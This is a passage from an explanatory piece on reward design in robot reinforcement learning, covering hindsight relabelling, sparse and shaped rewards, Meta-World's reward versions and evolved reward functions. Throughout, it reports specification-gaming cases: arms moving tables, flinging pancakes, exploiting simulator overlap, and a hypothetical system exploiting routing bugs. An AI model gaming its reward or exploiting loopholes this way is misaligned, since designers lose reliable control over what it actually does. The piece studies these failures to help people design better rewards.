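| Step | Box moves | Reward, target at 30 cm | Reward, target at 12 cm |
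|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 → 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 → 12 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 → 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

The third column contains no information about which actions were good. The algorithm can learn from the fourth column that the push in step 3 is worth making when the box is at 4 cm and the target is at 12 cm. It can then learn that step 2 was useful too, because it led to a position from which that push succeeds.

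The relabelled record is accurate because the same push moves the box the same distance whatever the target was. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. DDPG, which trained the Lego arm, is off-policy.

One neural network handles all targets, so what the arm learns about 12 cm also helps with the original target. A policy that can reach 12 cm will do passably at 14 cm, and its misses that end at 16 or 18 cm count as successes for those distances. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, in which the targets get harder as the arm improves. In the bit puzzle, HER raised the limit from 13 bits to 50.

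HER still depends on the arm moving the box by chance. If the arm never touches the box, the new target is the box's starting point, and the stored "success" consists of leaving the box where it was. Random motion often bumps a box but rarely grasps one. In the 2017 experiments, no policy learned pick-and-place until the researchers recorded a single state with the box already in the gripper and started half the training rollouts from it. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table, where the arm could push the box to them.

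Plappert and colleagues also point out a theoretical flaw. If one action sends the object somewhere at random and ends the rollout, that action always looks perfect in hindsight, because the target is relabelled to wherever the object lands. They had not seen this cause trouble in practice, but a wild hit at a puck is fairly similar.

### Results with the sparse reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starts. They counted a rollout as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. A version with a bonus for reaching rarely visited positions made some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

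Only one strategy for choosing new targets nearly solved sliding, the hardest task. It relabelled each step with places the object reached later in the same rollout, and stored four or eight relabelled copies of each original. Storing more than eight lowered performance because too little of the memory still used the real targets.

The researchers also ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with errors of about 1 cm added to its inputs, it succeeded in all five.

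### Shaped rewards on the same tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with shaped rewards calculated from the object's distance to the target before and after each action, with an adjustable weight and exponent. The best-performing reward was the negative squared distance after the action. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any of these rewards. Rescaling the rewards, capping large distances and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object did not help either.

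They offer two possible reasons. One is that the arm optimises something different from the success test. An arm that could place a box perfectly would satisfy both, but a learner has to choose among imperfect policies. Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm from the target, and another puts it exactly on target seven times in ten and knocks it 40 cm away the other three. The average final distance is 8 cm for the first and 12 cm for the second, and squaring the distances widens the difference. A distance reward therefore favours the first policy, which never passes a 5 cm test, over the second, which passes 70% of the time. This makes the distance reward and the success test a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

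The other reason is that a shaped reward penalizes clumsy attempts. In some of the experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all, and a simple calculation suggests why. If the box is 20 cm from the target and the arm leaves it there, the squared distance is 400. If the arm knocks it 10 cm in a direction it can't control, the squared distance becomes 100 when the box goes straight towards the target, 900 when it goes straight away, and 500 when it goes to either side. These four outcomes average 500, so an untrained arm does better by not touching the box. The best policy under this reward is still to push the box to the target, so the arm is stuck in the same way as the Lego arm that kept holding its brick. Under the sparse reward, a bad push doesn't lower the reward, because the arm was getting −1 anyway.

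The follow-up suggests that shaped rewards can work for such tasks, although this result is often taken to show that they don't. Plappert and colleagues compared sparse and shaped rewards, each with and without HER, on the released tasks. HER with the sparse reward again did best, but HER also learned from the shaped reward, and DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from the shaped reward than from the sparse one. The 2017 failure was evidently specific to its set-up. The second study used larger networks and a new search over training settings that covered all four combinations, but neither paper isolates which change caused the different result.

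Plappert and colleagues also give different reasons why the sparse reward works better under HER. The network that estimates returns can learn to separate success from failure more easily than it can learn a complicated function of distance. A distance reward also biases the arm towards moving the object straight to the goal, when getting a good grip first might work better. This second problem is similar to the Lego arm's awkward grasp.

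### What a success-only reward leaves open

A sparse reward gives no credit for completing part of a task, so the arm can't collect an intermediate reward like the 0.25 per step that kept the Lego arm holding its brick. HER preserves this property. If the arm pushes an object to 12 cm, HER counts the push as a success only for a target at 12 cm, and the arm still gets −1 when the target is at 30 cm.

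The reward depends only on the object's position, so a box earns full reward even if it arrives on its side or the arm hit it far too hard. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that the arm moved the box by a mixture of pushing and rolling. Where the designers cared about the method, they enforced it through the simulated world. They locked the fingers in the pushing task to prevent grasping, and put the targets of the pick-and-place task in the air so that pushing would not be enough. Designers can only block a shortcut this way if they anticipate it. In another experiment, an arm brought a block to its target by moving the table.

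The success test may also be too lenient or applied at the wrong moment. The boxes in the 2017 experiments were 5 cm wide, and the released tasks have a 5 cm tolerance, so a box of that size can be almost its full width out of place and still pass. Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for a single arm, originally counted a success if the object came close enough to the goal at *any* point in the rollout. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows this rule. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) instead requires the object to be close enough at the last step, because this is closer to what a real robot would need. Only the original rule counts a success when the arm sweeps an object across the goal and off the other side.

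The most common problem is still that the arm learns nothing. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a sparse reward with a shaped one in scenes reconstructed from photographs, keeping everything else the same. A simulated arm trained with each reward for about 3 million steps on four tasks, such as laying a banana on a cracker box. The sparse reward was 1 if the task was complete at the final step. The shaped reward rose in stages, with at most 1.2 for approaching the object, 4 to 5 for grasping it, 6 to 7 for carrying it over the goal and 10 for success. It also included penalties for such things as disturbing other objects.

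With the sparse reward, the arm never even reached an object from an ordinary start, although 40% of the training rollouts began closer to success, some with the object already held above the goal. With the shaped reward, it reached the object in all four tasks and lifted the banana in 119 of 128 test rollouts, but it completed none of the tasks. Penalties aside, each stage gave more reward than the one before, so the arm probably stopped at lifting because it had too little training, not because it had found a loophole. It trained for only three million steps, while the Lego arm needed up to 10 million with its full composite reward. Chopra and colleagues did not use HER, and their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns only from the current policy's rollouts, so it can't simply use relabelled ones. Policies trained to imitate 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task succeeded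 91% of the time on average.

### Meta-World's two sets of shaped rewards

Many benchmarks therefore still rely on hand-written shaped rewards. Meta-World is the best-documented example, because its developers wrote all of its rewards twice. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions and measures how the change affected published results.

For the first version, V1, the developers wrote one reward for picking up an object and placing it behind a wall. It rewarded the arm for following a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, descend. They then adapted this reward to the other tasks by deleting the steps each one didn't need. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others, McLean and colleagues write, optimising the reward would never have produced a policy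 with a high success rate. The rewards for those tasks were therefore misspecified, in a benchmark that many researchers were using to compare algorithms.

After users reported problems, the developers wrote a second set of rewards, V2, with a mostly separate reward for each task. They wanted PPO to be able to learn every task within 20 million steps. They also wanted the rewards to be minimally "opinionated", so that the arm would not have to make motions the task didn't need, such as rising to clear a wall. They found it hard to do both. PPO reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks, and the rewards still depend partly on how the arm does the task, such as whether the gripper holds the object.

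V2 expresses each condition as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully met. Where two conditions *a* and *b* must both hold, it combines them with a formula called the Hamacher product:

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*).

If *a* = 1, the result equals *b*, so once the arm has met one condition, the reward depends only on the other. If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the result is just under 0.1, so the arm can't make up for neglecting one condition by doing well on the other. This is a more careful version of the "and" in the wheeled-robot tutorial, because no value is negative.

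The two versions also differ in scale. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for success is around 1,200 per step in V1 and 10 in V2. Multiplying a reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can greatly affect a network that has to estimate returns for many tasks at once when some tasks have much larger rewards than others. All the multi-task algorithms that McLean and colleagues tested did better on V2.

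The developers had overwritten V1 without clear documentation, so researchers kept comparing new results on V2 with old results on V1. Some noticed the change, and *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the difference between its baseline scores and the original ones to the rewritten rewards. Comparing results across versions had a large effect on rankings. The table gives success rates in per cent on a set of ten tasks for three methods of sharing one network among tasks. The first column comes from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, and the other two are reruns by McLean and colleagues.

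| Method | As published in 2024 | All on V1 | All on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Most of MOORE's published 17-point lead over Soft Modularization came from a change of reward function. The comparison used a Soft Modularization score from the V1 reward and a MOORE score from the V2 reward. When both use V2, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead, and when both use V1, it leads by 10 points. The result is less clear on the full set of 50 tasks, because *Meta-World+* gives MOORE a V2 score of 65.3 in one table and 72.0 in another, and Soft Modularization's 65.8 lies between them.

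McLean and colleagues now provide both versions under explicit names, but researchers continue to adjust the rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a faster reimplementation of the benchmark had multiplied the shaped reward by 0.01, and restores the original scale. A high return also still doesn't guarantee success. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the method under test earned the highest return on Meta-World's door-opening task but had a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecisely designed reward that a policy can exploit. Some researchers go back to rewarding only success where that is feasible. *V-Simba* (2026) uses eight Meta-World tasks and replaces the shaped reward with a completion signal in the four easier ones, which include pushing a coffee mug and sweeping an object into a hole.

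## Shorter cases: a moved table, a thrown pancake and overlapping parts

Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind post's first author, maintains a public spreadsheet of specification gaming that includes the flipped brick. Krakovna started it in April 2018 with 30 examples, mostly from earlier lists, and it had about 60 by April 2020. Anyone can submit a case through an online form. A copy saved in 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, but the newest work it cites dates from 2021, so the live list may be longer.

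Most of the 62 entries are about computer games, evolved creatures or software, and only seven are about handling objects. These include the brick, an arm that knocked its disabled gripper open and a hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Two others, a moved table and a thrown pancake, come from outside the research literature. The reward explains both behaviours, which otherwise look like simple jokes.

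### The moved table

In the Fetch pushing task, an arm trained with HER got the block to the target by moving the table, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*. The one-sentence entry cites a user's 2018 GitHub report and doesn't explain how the arm moved the table or how often this happened.

The reward depends on the distance between the block and the target, both measured as positions in the room. If the block is 20 cm short of the target and the arm shoves the whole table 20 cm in the right direction, the distance falls to zero, even though the block hasn't moved across the tabletop. The designers assumed that the table would stay where it was, but a simulated table can move unless someone fixes it to the floor or makes it heavy enough.

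HER may have made this easier to learn. If the arm bumps the table and the block shifts 3 cm, HER relabels the attempt and stores the bump as a correct way to move the block 3 cm.

Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) describes a similar case, in which a friend's simulated arm had to reach a point above a table. The point was defined relative to the table, which wasn't anchored. The arm hit the table so hard that the table fell over, taking the target point with it, and the point happened to land next to the end of the arm. The moving table brought the target to the arm, rather than the block to the target as in the Fetch case. When a reward is based on the distance between two things, a policy can earn it by moving either one or whatever they rest on.

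Anchoring the table fixes both cases. A designer could also end the rollout when the table moves, but would have to anticipate that it might move.

### The thrown pancake

In 2018 a developer working in Unity, a game engine with its own physics simulator, tried to train a robotic arm to make pancakes. As a first step, the arm had to keep a pancake in a frying pan. It received a small reward for every frame of the simulation, and the session ended when the pancake hit the floor. The developer expected the arm to hold the pan steady, but it flung the pancake as far as it could.

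The reward function counted any pancake that wasn't on the floor as being in the pan, so a pancake in flight earned the same reward per frame. But flights are short, and the developer pointed out that the arm would have earned more by keeping the pancake in the pan.

As an invented example of how large the gap can be, suppose the pan is 1 metre above the floor, the simulator runs at 50 frames per second, each frame earns 1 point and a session lasts at most 10 seconds.

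| What happens to the pancake | Time before it lands | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| It slides off the pan at once | 0.45 s | 23 |
| The arm throws it upwards at 5 m/s | 1.2 s | 60 |
| The arm throws it upwards at 8 m/s | 1.7 s | 87 |
| It stays in the pan | never lands | 500 |

An untrained arm loses the pancake almost immediately. Throwing it slightly harder earns a few more points, so training makes the throws stronger. To learn to balance the pancake, the arm would first have to throw more gently for a while, which earns less. It got stuck in the same way as the Lego arm, even though the policy the developer wanted would have earned the most reward.

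*Specification Gaming Examples* leaves this out. It says the robot learned to throw the pancake as high as possible to maximise the pancake's time off the ground, which suggests that throwing was the best the robot could do under the reward.

The developer then added a reward for how close the pancake was to the centre of the pan. With this change, the arm received less reward per frame when the pancake was in the air than when it was in the pan, and it learned to keep the pancake in the pan until the session ended.

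A second robot in the same project, which had to carry butter across a counter to a plate, did have a wrong reward. In the final version, delivering the butter earned 2 points and ended the session, each frame subtracted 0.05, and the robot got a small extra reward for being near the plate. In an earlier draft that extra reward was too large, so the robot stopped just short of the plate to keep collecting it. If being beside the plate had earned 0.25 per frame, for example, the robot would have gained 0.2 per frame after the time penalty, so waiting for more than 10 frames would have earned more than the 2 points for delivery. More training would only have made the robot better at waiting, though it could in principle have fixed the pancake arm.

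### Parts that pass through each other

Solid objects in a simulator can overlap. The simulator computes positions at intervals, so a moving part can end up partly inside another before the program detects the overlap and pushes them apart. A millimetre of overlap hardly matters for a box on a table, but it matters a great deal when an arm has to put a peg into a hole only half a millimetre wider than the peg.

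In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated Franka arm on such tasks, with pegs of 8 to 16 mm and clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Their simulator computed the physics 120 times a second, the highest rate they found practical. At that rate, a peg moving at 10 cm per second travels about 0.8 mm between computations, more than the whole clearance.

The goal is to insert a peg fully into its hole. The reward increases as the peg's surface gets closer to where it would be after insertion. This is a sensible measure if the peg can get there only through the opening. But if the parts can overlap, the arm can also get the peg closer by pressing it into the solid material around the hole.

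Tang and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit such errors and then fail on a real robot. They cite earlier work for this but don't describe a particular policy that did it. *Specification Gaming Examples* contains a clear case of simulated bodies exploiting overlap, though they were evolved creatures rather than arms. The creatures sank into the floor between time steps and gained free energy when the simulator pushed them out.

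Their remedy measures the overlap and reduces the reward accordingly. For each rollout, a program

1. picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg;
2. works out where each point lies relative to the socket, the part with the hole;
3. computes how deep each point is inside the socket's solid material, if it is inside at all;
4. keeps the largest depth, *d*.

If *d* is more than 1 mm, the learning algorithm ignores the rollout's return. Otherwise it multiplies the return by

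1 − tanh(*d*/ε),

where ε sets how quickly the factor falls. With no overlap the factor is 1. If ε were 1 mm, an overlap of 0.1 mm would leave 90% of the return, 0.5 mm would leave 54% and 0.9 mm would leave 28%. (This works as a penalty only when the return is positive. Multiplying a negative return by a fraction would raise it.)

The researchers compared four versions of the training: no correction, only the 1 mm cut-off, only the weighting, and both together. They tested each version in 5,000 simulated attempts and counted successes in several ways. The strictest count accepted only insertions with less than 0.5 mm of overlap, and the loosest accepted every insertion. The first three versions never got above 40% on either of these two counts. With both corrections, the success rate was between 84.9% and 87.6% on all the counts.

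These results are good evidence for the correction, but weaker evidence that the uncorrected arm was exploiting the false physics. An arm that had learned to push pegs through solid material into the hole would do well on the loose count and badly on the strict one, but the uncorrected arm did badly on both. The success rates alone don't show whether it collected reward by pressing the peg into the socket without ever inserting it, or whether the false physics simply made the task harder to learn.

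We can also only guess why both corrections were needed. One possible reason is that the cut-off alone gives full reward to a rollout with 0.9 mm of overlap, which is more than the clearance, while the weighting alone still trains the policy on rollouts with badly wrong physics.

A real peg can't overlap with a real socket, so trying the policy on a physical robot is a good test. The arm fully inserted the pegs in 46 of 60 attempts. Most failures happened because the part slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole.

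Tang and colleagues also found a flaw in a common assembly reward that would remain even in a perfect simulator. The reward depends on how far a few points along the peg's long axis are from their goal positions. Turning a rectangular peg about that axis doesn't move the points, so the reward is the same whether or not the peg is turned to fit the hole. Adding points off the axis fixes this for rectangular pegs, but the reward then penalises turning a round peg, which fits at any angle. With the overlap correction in place, the success rate was 15.4% with the points along the axis and 54.2% with the larger set. The reward based on the peg's surface gave 88.6%. It compares shapes, so it treats two orientations as equal exactly when the peg looks the same in both.

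### Is a simulator error only a bug?

One could argue that overlapping parts are not a case of misspecification, because the reward formula is fine and the bug is in the physics simulator. Once someone fixed the bug, the same reward would produce the right behaviour, and a real robot would never have the problem.

Krakovna and colleagues consider this objection in the DeepMind post. They reply that the underlying problem is a false assumption, which the bug happened to reveal. Designers write a reward for the states they believe are possible and rely on the physics to exclude the rest. If solid parts can overlap, a peg can be near its goal position without being in the hole. Similarly, the Lego designers treated a brick's height as evidence that the hand was holding it. In both cases the arm could reach a state that the designers had not considered, and the reward was wrong in that state.

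Their example from outside simulation is a traffic management system. Its designers might assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, and a capable enough system could find one and exploit it. Designers usually don't write down such assumptions, because the details never occurred to them.

The objection is right that the two kinds of error differ in practice. A policy that depends on overlapping parts stops working on a real robot, where the peg presses against the socket. A policy trained on a wrong reward can carry over to a real robot and still do the wrong thing. A butter robot that waits beside the plate in simulation would also wait beside a real plate. The second kind of error is worse for someone who plans to use the robot.

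When a simulator's physics can't be made to match the assumptions behind the reward, the designer has to change the training to allow for the mismatch. Tang and colleagues consider some overlap between parts unavoidable in simulations of this kind, especially when they have to run in real time, so they kept the imperfect simulator and changed how much each rollout's return counted.

"Bug" is an even less accurate description of the moved table. Real tables move when a strong arm pushes them, so the simulator may have computed the physics correctly. The designers mistakenly assumed the table would stay in place, and a real arm at an unanchored table could exploit the same mistake.

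### What the list is worth as evidence

Two more entries in the list are about handling objects, and in a third, a walking robot carries a ball. The table also includes a story from Irpan that isn't in the list.

| Intended outcome | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks so that one keeps touching a sensor on the wall | The agent pressed an object against the sensor in a precise way, and because of a bug the sensor stayed on after contact ended | Paper, 2019 |
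| Push a green object onto a red marker | The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the image classifier that supplied the reward reported certain success | Blog post with animation, 2019 |
| Carry a ball on the back of a four-legged robot | The robot dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor | Blog post with animation, 2017 |
| Pick up a hammer and drive in a nail | A simulated hand punched the nail in. After the designers added a reward for picking up the hammer, it threw the hammer at the nail | Second-hand story in a blog post, 2018 |

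The evidence varies in quality. Of the seven object-handling entries in the list, four cite a research paper or its accompanying post, two cite other blog posts or project pages, and the moved table cites a bug report. All but the moved table and the wall sensor link to a video or image of the behaviour. Neither the hammer story nor Irpan's story of the falling table can be traced to a first-hand account. Irpan heard both from other researchers and had seen no video of either, but found them plausible from experience.

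The reported cases are enough to show that such failures happen with many kinds of robots and rewards. They also help answer the common objection to any single case that the designers should just have closed the loophole. Each loophole looks obvious afterwards, but it's harder to believe that dozens of separate teams were all careless.

The list can't show how often these failures happen, because nobody counted the training runs in which the reward worked, and people don't submit dull failures, such as an arm that hovers beside a block for a day. Krakovna also selects the entries, keeping those that look like clear hacks rather than just poor solutions. People kept sending in examples, and the list grew from 30 entries to about 60 in two years, but that growth isn't evidence that the failures became more common.

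Irpan, who was working in robotics at the time, called reward hacking "the exception" and thought that learners much more often get stuck on a poor solution because they explore badly. This is one practitioner's impression, but two of the list's entries support it. The pancake arm and, at least on the full stacking task, the brick-flipping arm could both have earned more of their specified reward by behaving differently.

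Calculating how often reward design fails requires counting everyone who tried to design a reward, including those whose rewards worked. Booth and colleagues' study of reward designers includes such a count, but only for a toy task on a small grid.

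## Evolved robots and evolved reward functions

People wrote all the reward functions described so far, mostly by trial and error. An *evolutionary algorithm* can automate the trials. It keeps a set of candidates, scores each one with a *fitness function*, discards the low scorers and replaces them with altered copies of the high scorers.

Researchers use "evolved" for two set-ups. In the older one, an evolutionary algorithm searches over controllers, the programs that move the robot. A fixed fitness function scores each controller's whole rollout, so the algorithm needs no reward function and the robot doesn't have to learn anything. In the newer one, the algorithm searches over reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each reward function, and the fitness function scores the trained policy. A person still has to write the fitness function in both set-ups.

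### The disabled gripper

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about evolved behaviour, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted. One comes from work by Ecarlat and colleagues (2015) with a robot arm and a small box on a table. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one, to evolve a set of controllers that would move the box to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the controllers moved the box around the table, grasped it and even threw it into a basket.

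In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. But some controllers made the arm push the box towards its base, move the closed gripper near the box, and then sweep the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers open around the box, and the arm could then carry it to many more positions.

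Lehman and colleagues list this case under bugs rather than misspecified fitness functions. That seems right, because the fitness function favoured moving the box to many places, and the arm did that. The mistake was in the simulation, where the researchers had presumably removed control of the fingers without making them rigid. The designers of the Fetch pushing task also relied on locked fingers to prevent grasping. Whether the trick would work on a physical arm depends on how easily its disabled fingers give way.

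The account is probably first-hand, because everyone whose anecdote was selected became a co-author. It omits how many controllers grasped the box and how reliably they did it.

Lehman and colleagues also describe an older case in which a motor was disabled by accident. Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) were evolving neural networks that moved a simulated arm to a point in the air, and the search suddenly took five times as long. A change to the simulator had switched off the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn towards distant targets. The evolved networks slowly turned the elbow away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round by inertia, and repeated this until the arm reached the target.

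### Creatures that fell over

In Karl Sims's experiments (1994), the fitness function itself was wrong. It measured a virtual creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over instead of walking. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached, so a tall tower that stood still could score well. To prevent this, Krcah then measured the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. They scored nearly ten times better without jumping. The Lego arm similarly earned its grasp reward by turning over a brick so that the brick's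 underside rose.

Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. Their collection, like Krakovna's list, leaves out dull failures, so this claim is compatible with Irpan's view that reward hacking is the exception.

### Searching for a reward function

When the candidates are reward functions, there are two searches, one inside the other. The inner one is ordinary reinforcement learning. Given a reward function R, a learning algorithm L trains a policy

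π_R = L(R).

The outer search looks for the reward function whose trained policy has the highest fitness F:

R* = arg max_R E[F(π_R)].

Here "arg max" means the R that makes the expression largest, and E is an average over the randomness in training and testing. L(R) is the policy that the algorithm learns in the time available, which may be far from the best policy under R. A reward function can therefore be selected because it is easy to learn from.

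One generation of the search might go as follows for the arm that has to lift a block. All numbers are invented. The reward is

reward = −*a* × (distance from gripper to block) + *b* × (height of block above its start) − *c* × (effort),

with lengths in metres, and holding the block takes 1 more unit of effort per step than hovering beside it. The designers don't know which weights to choose, so they start with four random sets. The fitness is the number of test rollouts, out of 50, that pass the success test.

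| Candidate | *a* | *b* | *c* | Successful lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 0.6 | 31 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0.1 | 12 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |

1. The algorithm trains four policies from scratch, one with each reward function.
2. It runs each policy 50 times and counts the successful lifts.
3. It discards A and D. Under A, the effort of holding the block costs more than the 0.5 per step that a 10 cm lift earns. Under D, nothing draws the gripper to the block. The algorithm doesn't need these explanations, because it uses only the scores.
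4. It makes two new candidates. One combines *a* from C with *b* and *c* from B, giving 8, 20 and 0.6. The other is a copy of B with small random changes, such as 1, 23 and 0.5.
5. The next generation consists of B, C and the two new candidates.

The algorithm never compares the rewards that the policies collected. Doubling all the weights would double the total reward without making the arm any better at lifting.

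The fitness function can be a plain success test, because the outer search needs only one number per policy. But if all four candidates had scored 0, the algorithm could not have ranked them. Sparse rewards would then cause the same problem in the outer search as they do in training, but each score would take much more compute because it requires a full training run.

### Why the fitness may be a poor reward

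If the designers already have a fitness function, they could use it as the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this on the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues later adapted for their study of reward designers. The original grid has 6 × 6 squares and some internal walls, and an agent lives for 75,000 steps. As in the later version, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and its fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

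Singh and colleagues tested all 3,240 candidate reward functions, each consisting of four numbers between −1 and 1, instead of evolving them. The result therefore shows which reward functions an evolutionary search would be meant to find.

| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
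| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is in the first two rows, where a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, so drinking improves its reward at once. With the fitness as its reward, the agent would first have to eat, and then learn over many attempts that drinking beforehand had made eating possible. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one contained such a thirst penalty. Results depended heavily on the size of the penalty and were best at 0.04. If the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat often enough, like the agent that stayed at the water in the example from Booth's participant.

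The small negative rewards also helped exploration. The agent starts with an estimate close to zero for every action. If an action leads to a negative reward, its estimate falls and the untried actions look better, so the agent tries those next. A reward that is 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise never lowers an estimate this way. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why it did very badly.

In a second experiment, food was hidden in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour could raise the agent's fitness then. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger slightly less when a box was half open. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. With the best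 fitness-based reward, the agent did not start learning that opening boxes leads to food until step 10,000.

These advantages exist because the learner is limited. Q-learning, the algorithm in both experiments, eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. With unlimited time, the agent could use the fitness itself as its reward and lose little or nothing.

### Evolving formulas

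Testing every combination is feasible for four numbers but not for a robot's reward function. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used *genetic programming*, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are small programs. It can change a formula's structure as well as its weights. For the block-lifting arm, it might turn "height − distance" into "height × grip − distance".

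Niekum ran this search on the same food-and-water grid. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward did better than the one Singh and colleagues found, because the search wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position gave a slightly better reward, although for about the first ten generations this search did worse than the one without position. Niekum also added two or four inputs of random numbers, and the search slowed down relatively little, so it could evidently learn to ignore irrelevant inputs.

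Niekum wanted rewards that define a new problem whose solution is close to the original problem's but easier to find. This allows much more freedom than potential-based shaping, but it gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The only evidence that an evolved reward leads to the right behaviour is the fitness of the policies trained with it.

These were early results on a small grid. A longer paper, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), identifies three situations where the method may be most useful: when the agent faces many different environments, when the environment changes during its life, and when its life is short. In a bibliography of genetic programming, W. Langdon comments that the gains seem slight in an unchanging environment and larger when the environment changes or the agent's life is short. This fits the explanation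 that a better reward mainly saves learning time.

### Evolved weights for driving and walking

Researchers at Google applied the idea to robots on a larger scale with a method called AutoRL. A person chooses the terms of the reward function, and the search sets their weights.

Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive through a building using a laser distance sensor. One task was to reach a goal point, and the other was to follow a path marked by waypoints. The reward for reaching a point had six terms: time taken, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival. The fitness for that task was whether the robot arrived, and for path following it was the share of waypoints the robot reached.

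The search trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for 5 million steps each. It drew the first weights at random and chose later ones with an evolutionary method that uses the scores of completed training runs. After finding the best reward, it searched for the best neural network sizes. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days.

| Task | Where tested | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|---|
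| Reach a point | Training | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Reach a point | Three new buildings | 86.5% | 89% |
| Follow a path | Training | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Follow a path | Three new buildings | 88.3% | 98.7% |

The AutoRL robot's lead in reaching a point almost disappeared in the new buildings. One likely reason is that the tests allowed more time than the 100-second training rollouts. The robot with hand-chosen weights kept twirling as it switched between forward and reverse, which made its paths longer, but the extra time let it arrive anyway. The twirling was still a fault, because the sensor couldn't see behind the robot. The robot trained by AutoRL drove smoothly forwards. The search had also changed the networks, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

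The policies also worked on a physical Fetch robot. It completed all three runs on each route, including one of about 80 metres, without a collision.

In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) left the networks and other training settings unchanged, which makes their comparison cleaner. They used four standard benchmarks with simulated robots: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to travel and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each benchmark already had a reward function that combined progress with an effort penalty, a bonus for staying alive and, except for the walker, an impact penalty. The search kept these terms and changed only their weights. It trained up to 1,000 agents per experiment, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next weights to try. Faust and colleagues call this search evolutionary,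 although it doesn't breed candidates.

They compared it with a similar search that kept the standard reward and tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. The comparison is fair because both methods select the best of many training runs. With soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, the reward search did better on all four robots. The travelling humanoid went nearly six times as far, a gain of 489%, but the gains on simpler robots were relatively small. With PPO, the reward search did better only on the walker and the travelling humanoid.

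### When the fitness function is wrong

The outer search keeps whichever reward function leads to the highest fitness, so it will also select reward functions that exploit loopholes in the fitness function. If the success test checks the block's height only at the last step, a reward function that teaches the arm to bat the block upwards could beat one that teaches it to lift the block. The exploit would be built into the winning weights, where an engineer is unlikely to notice it.

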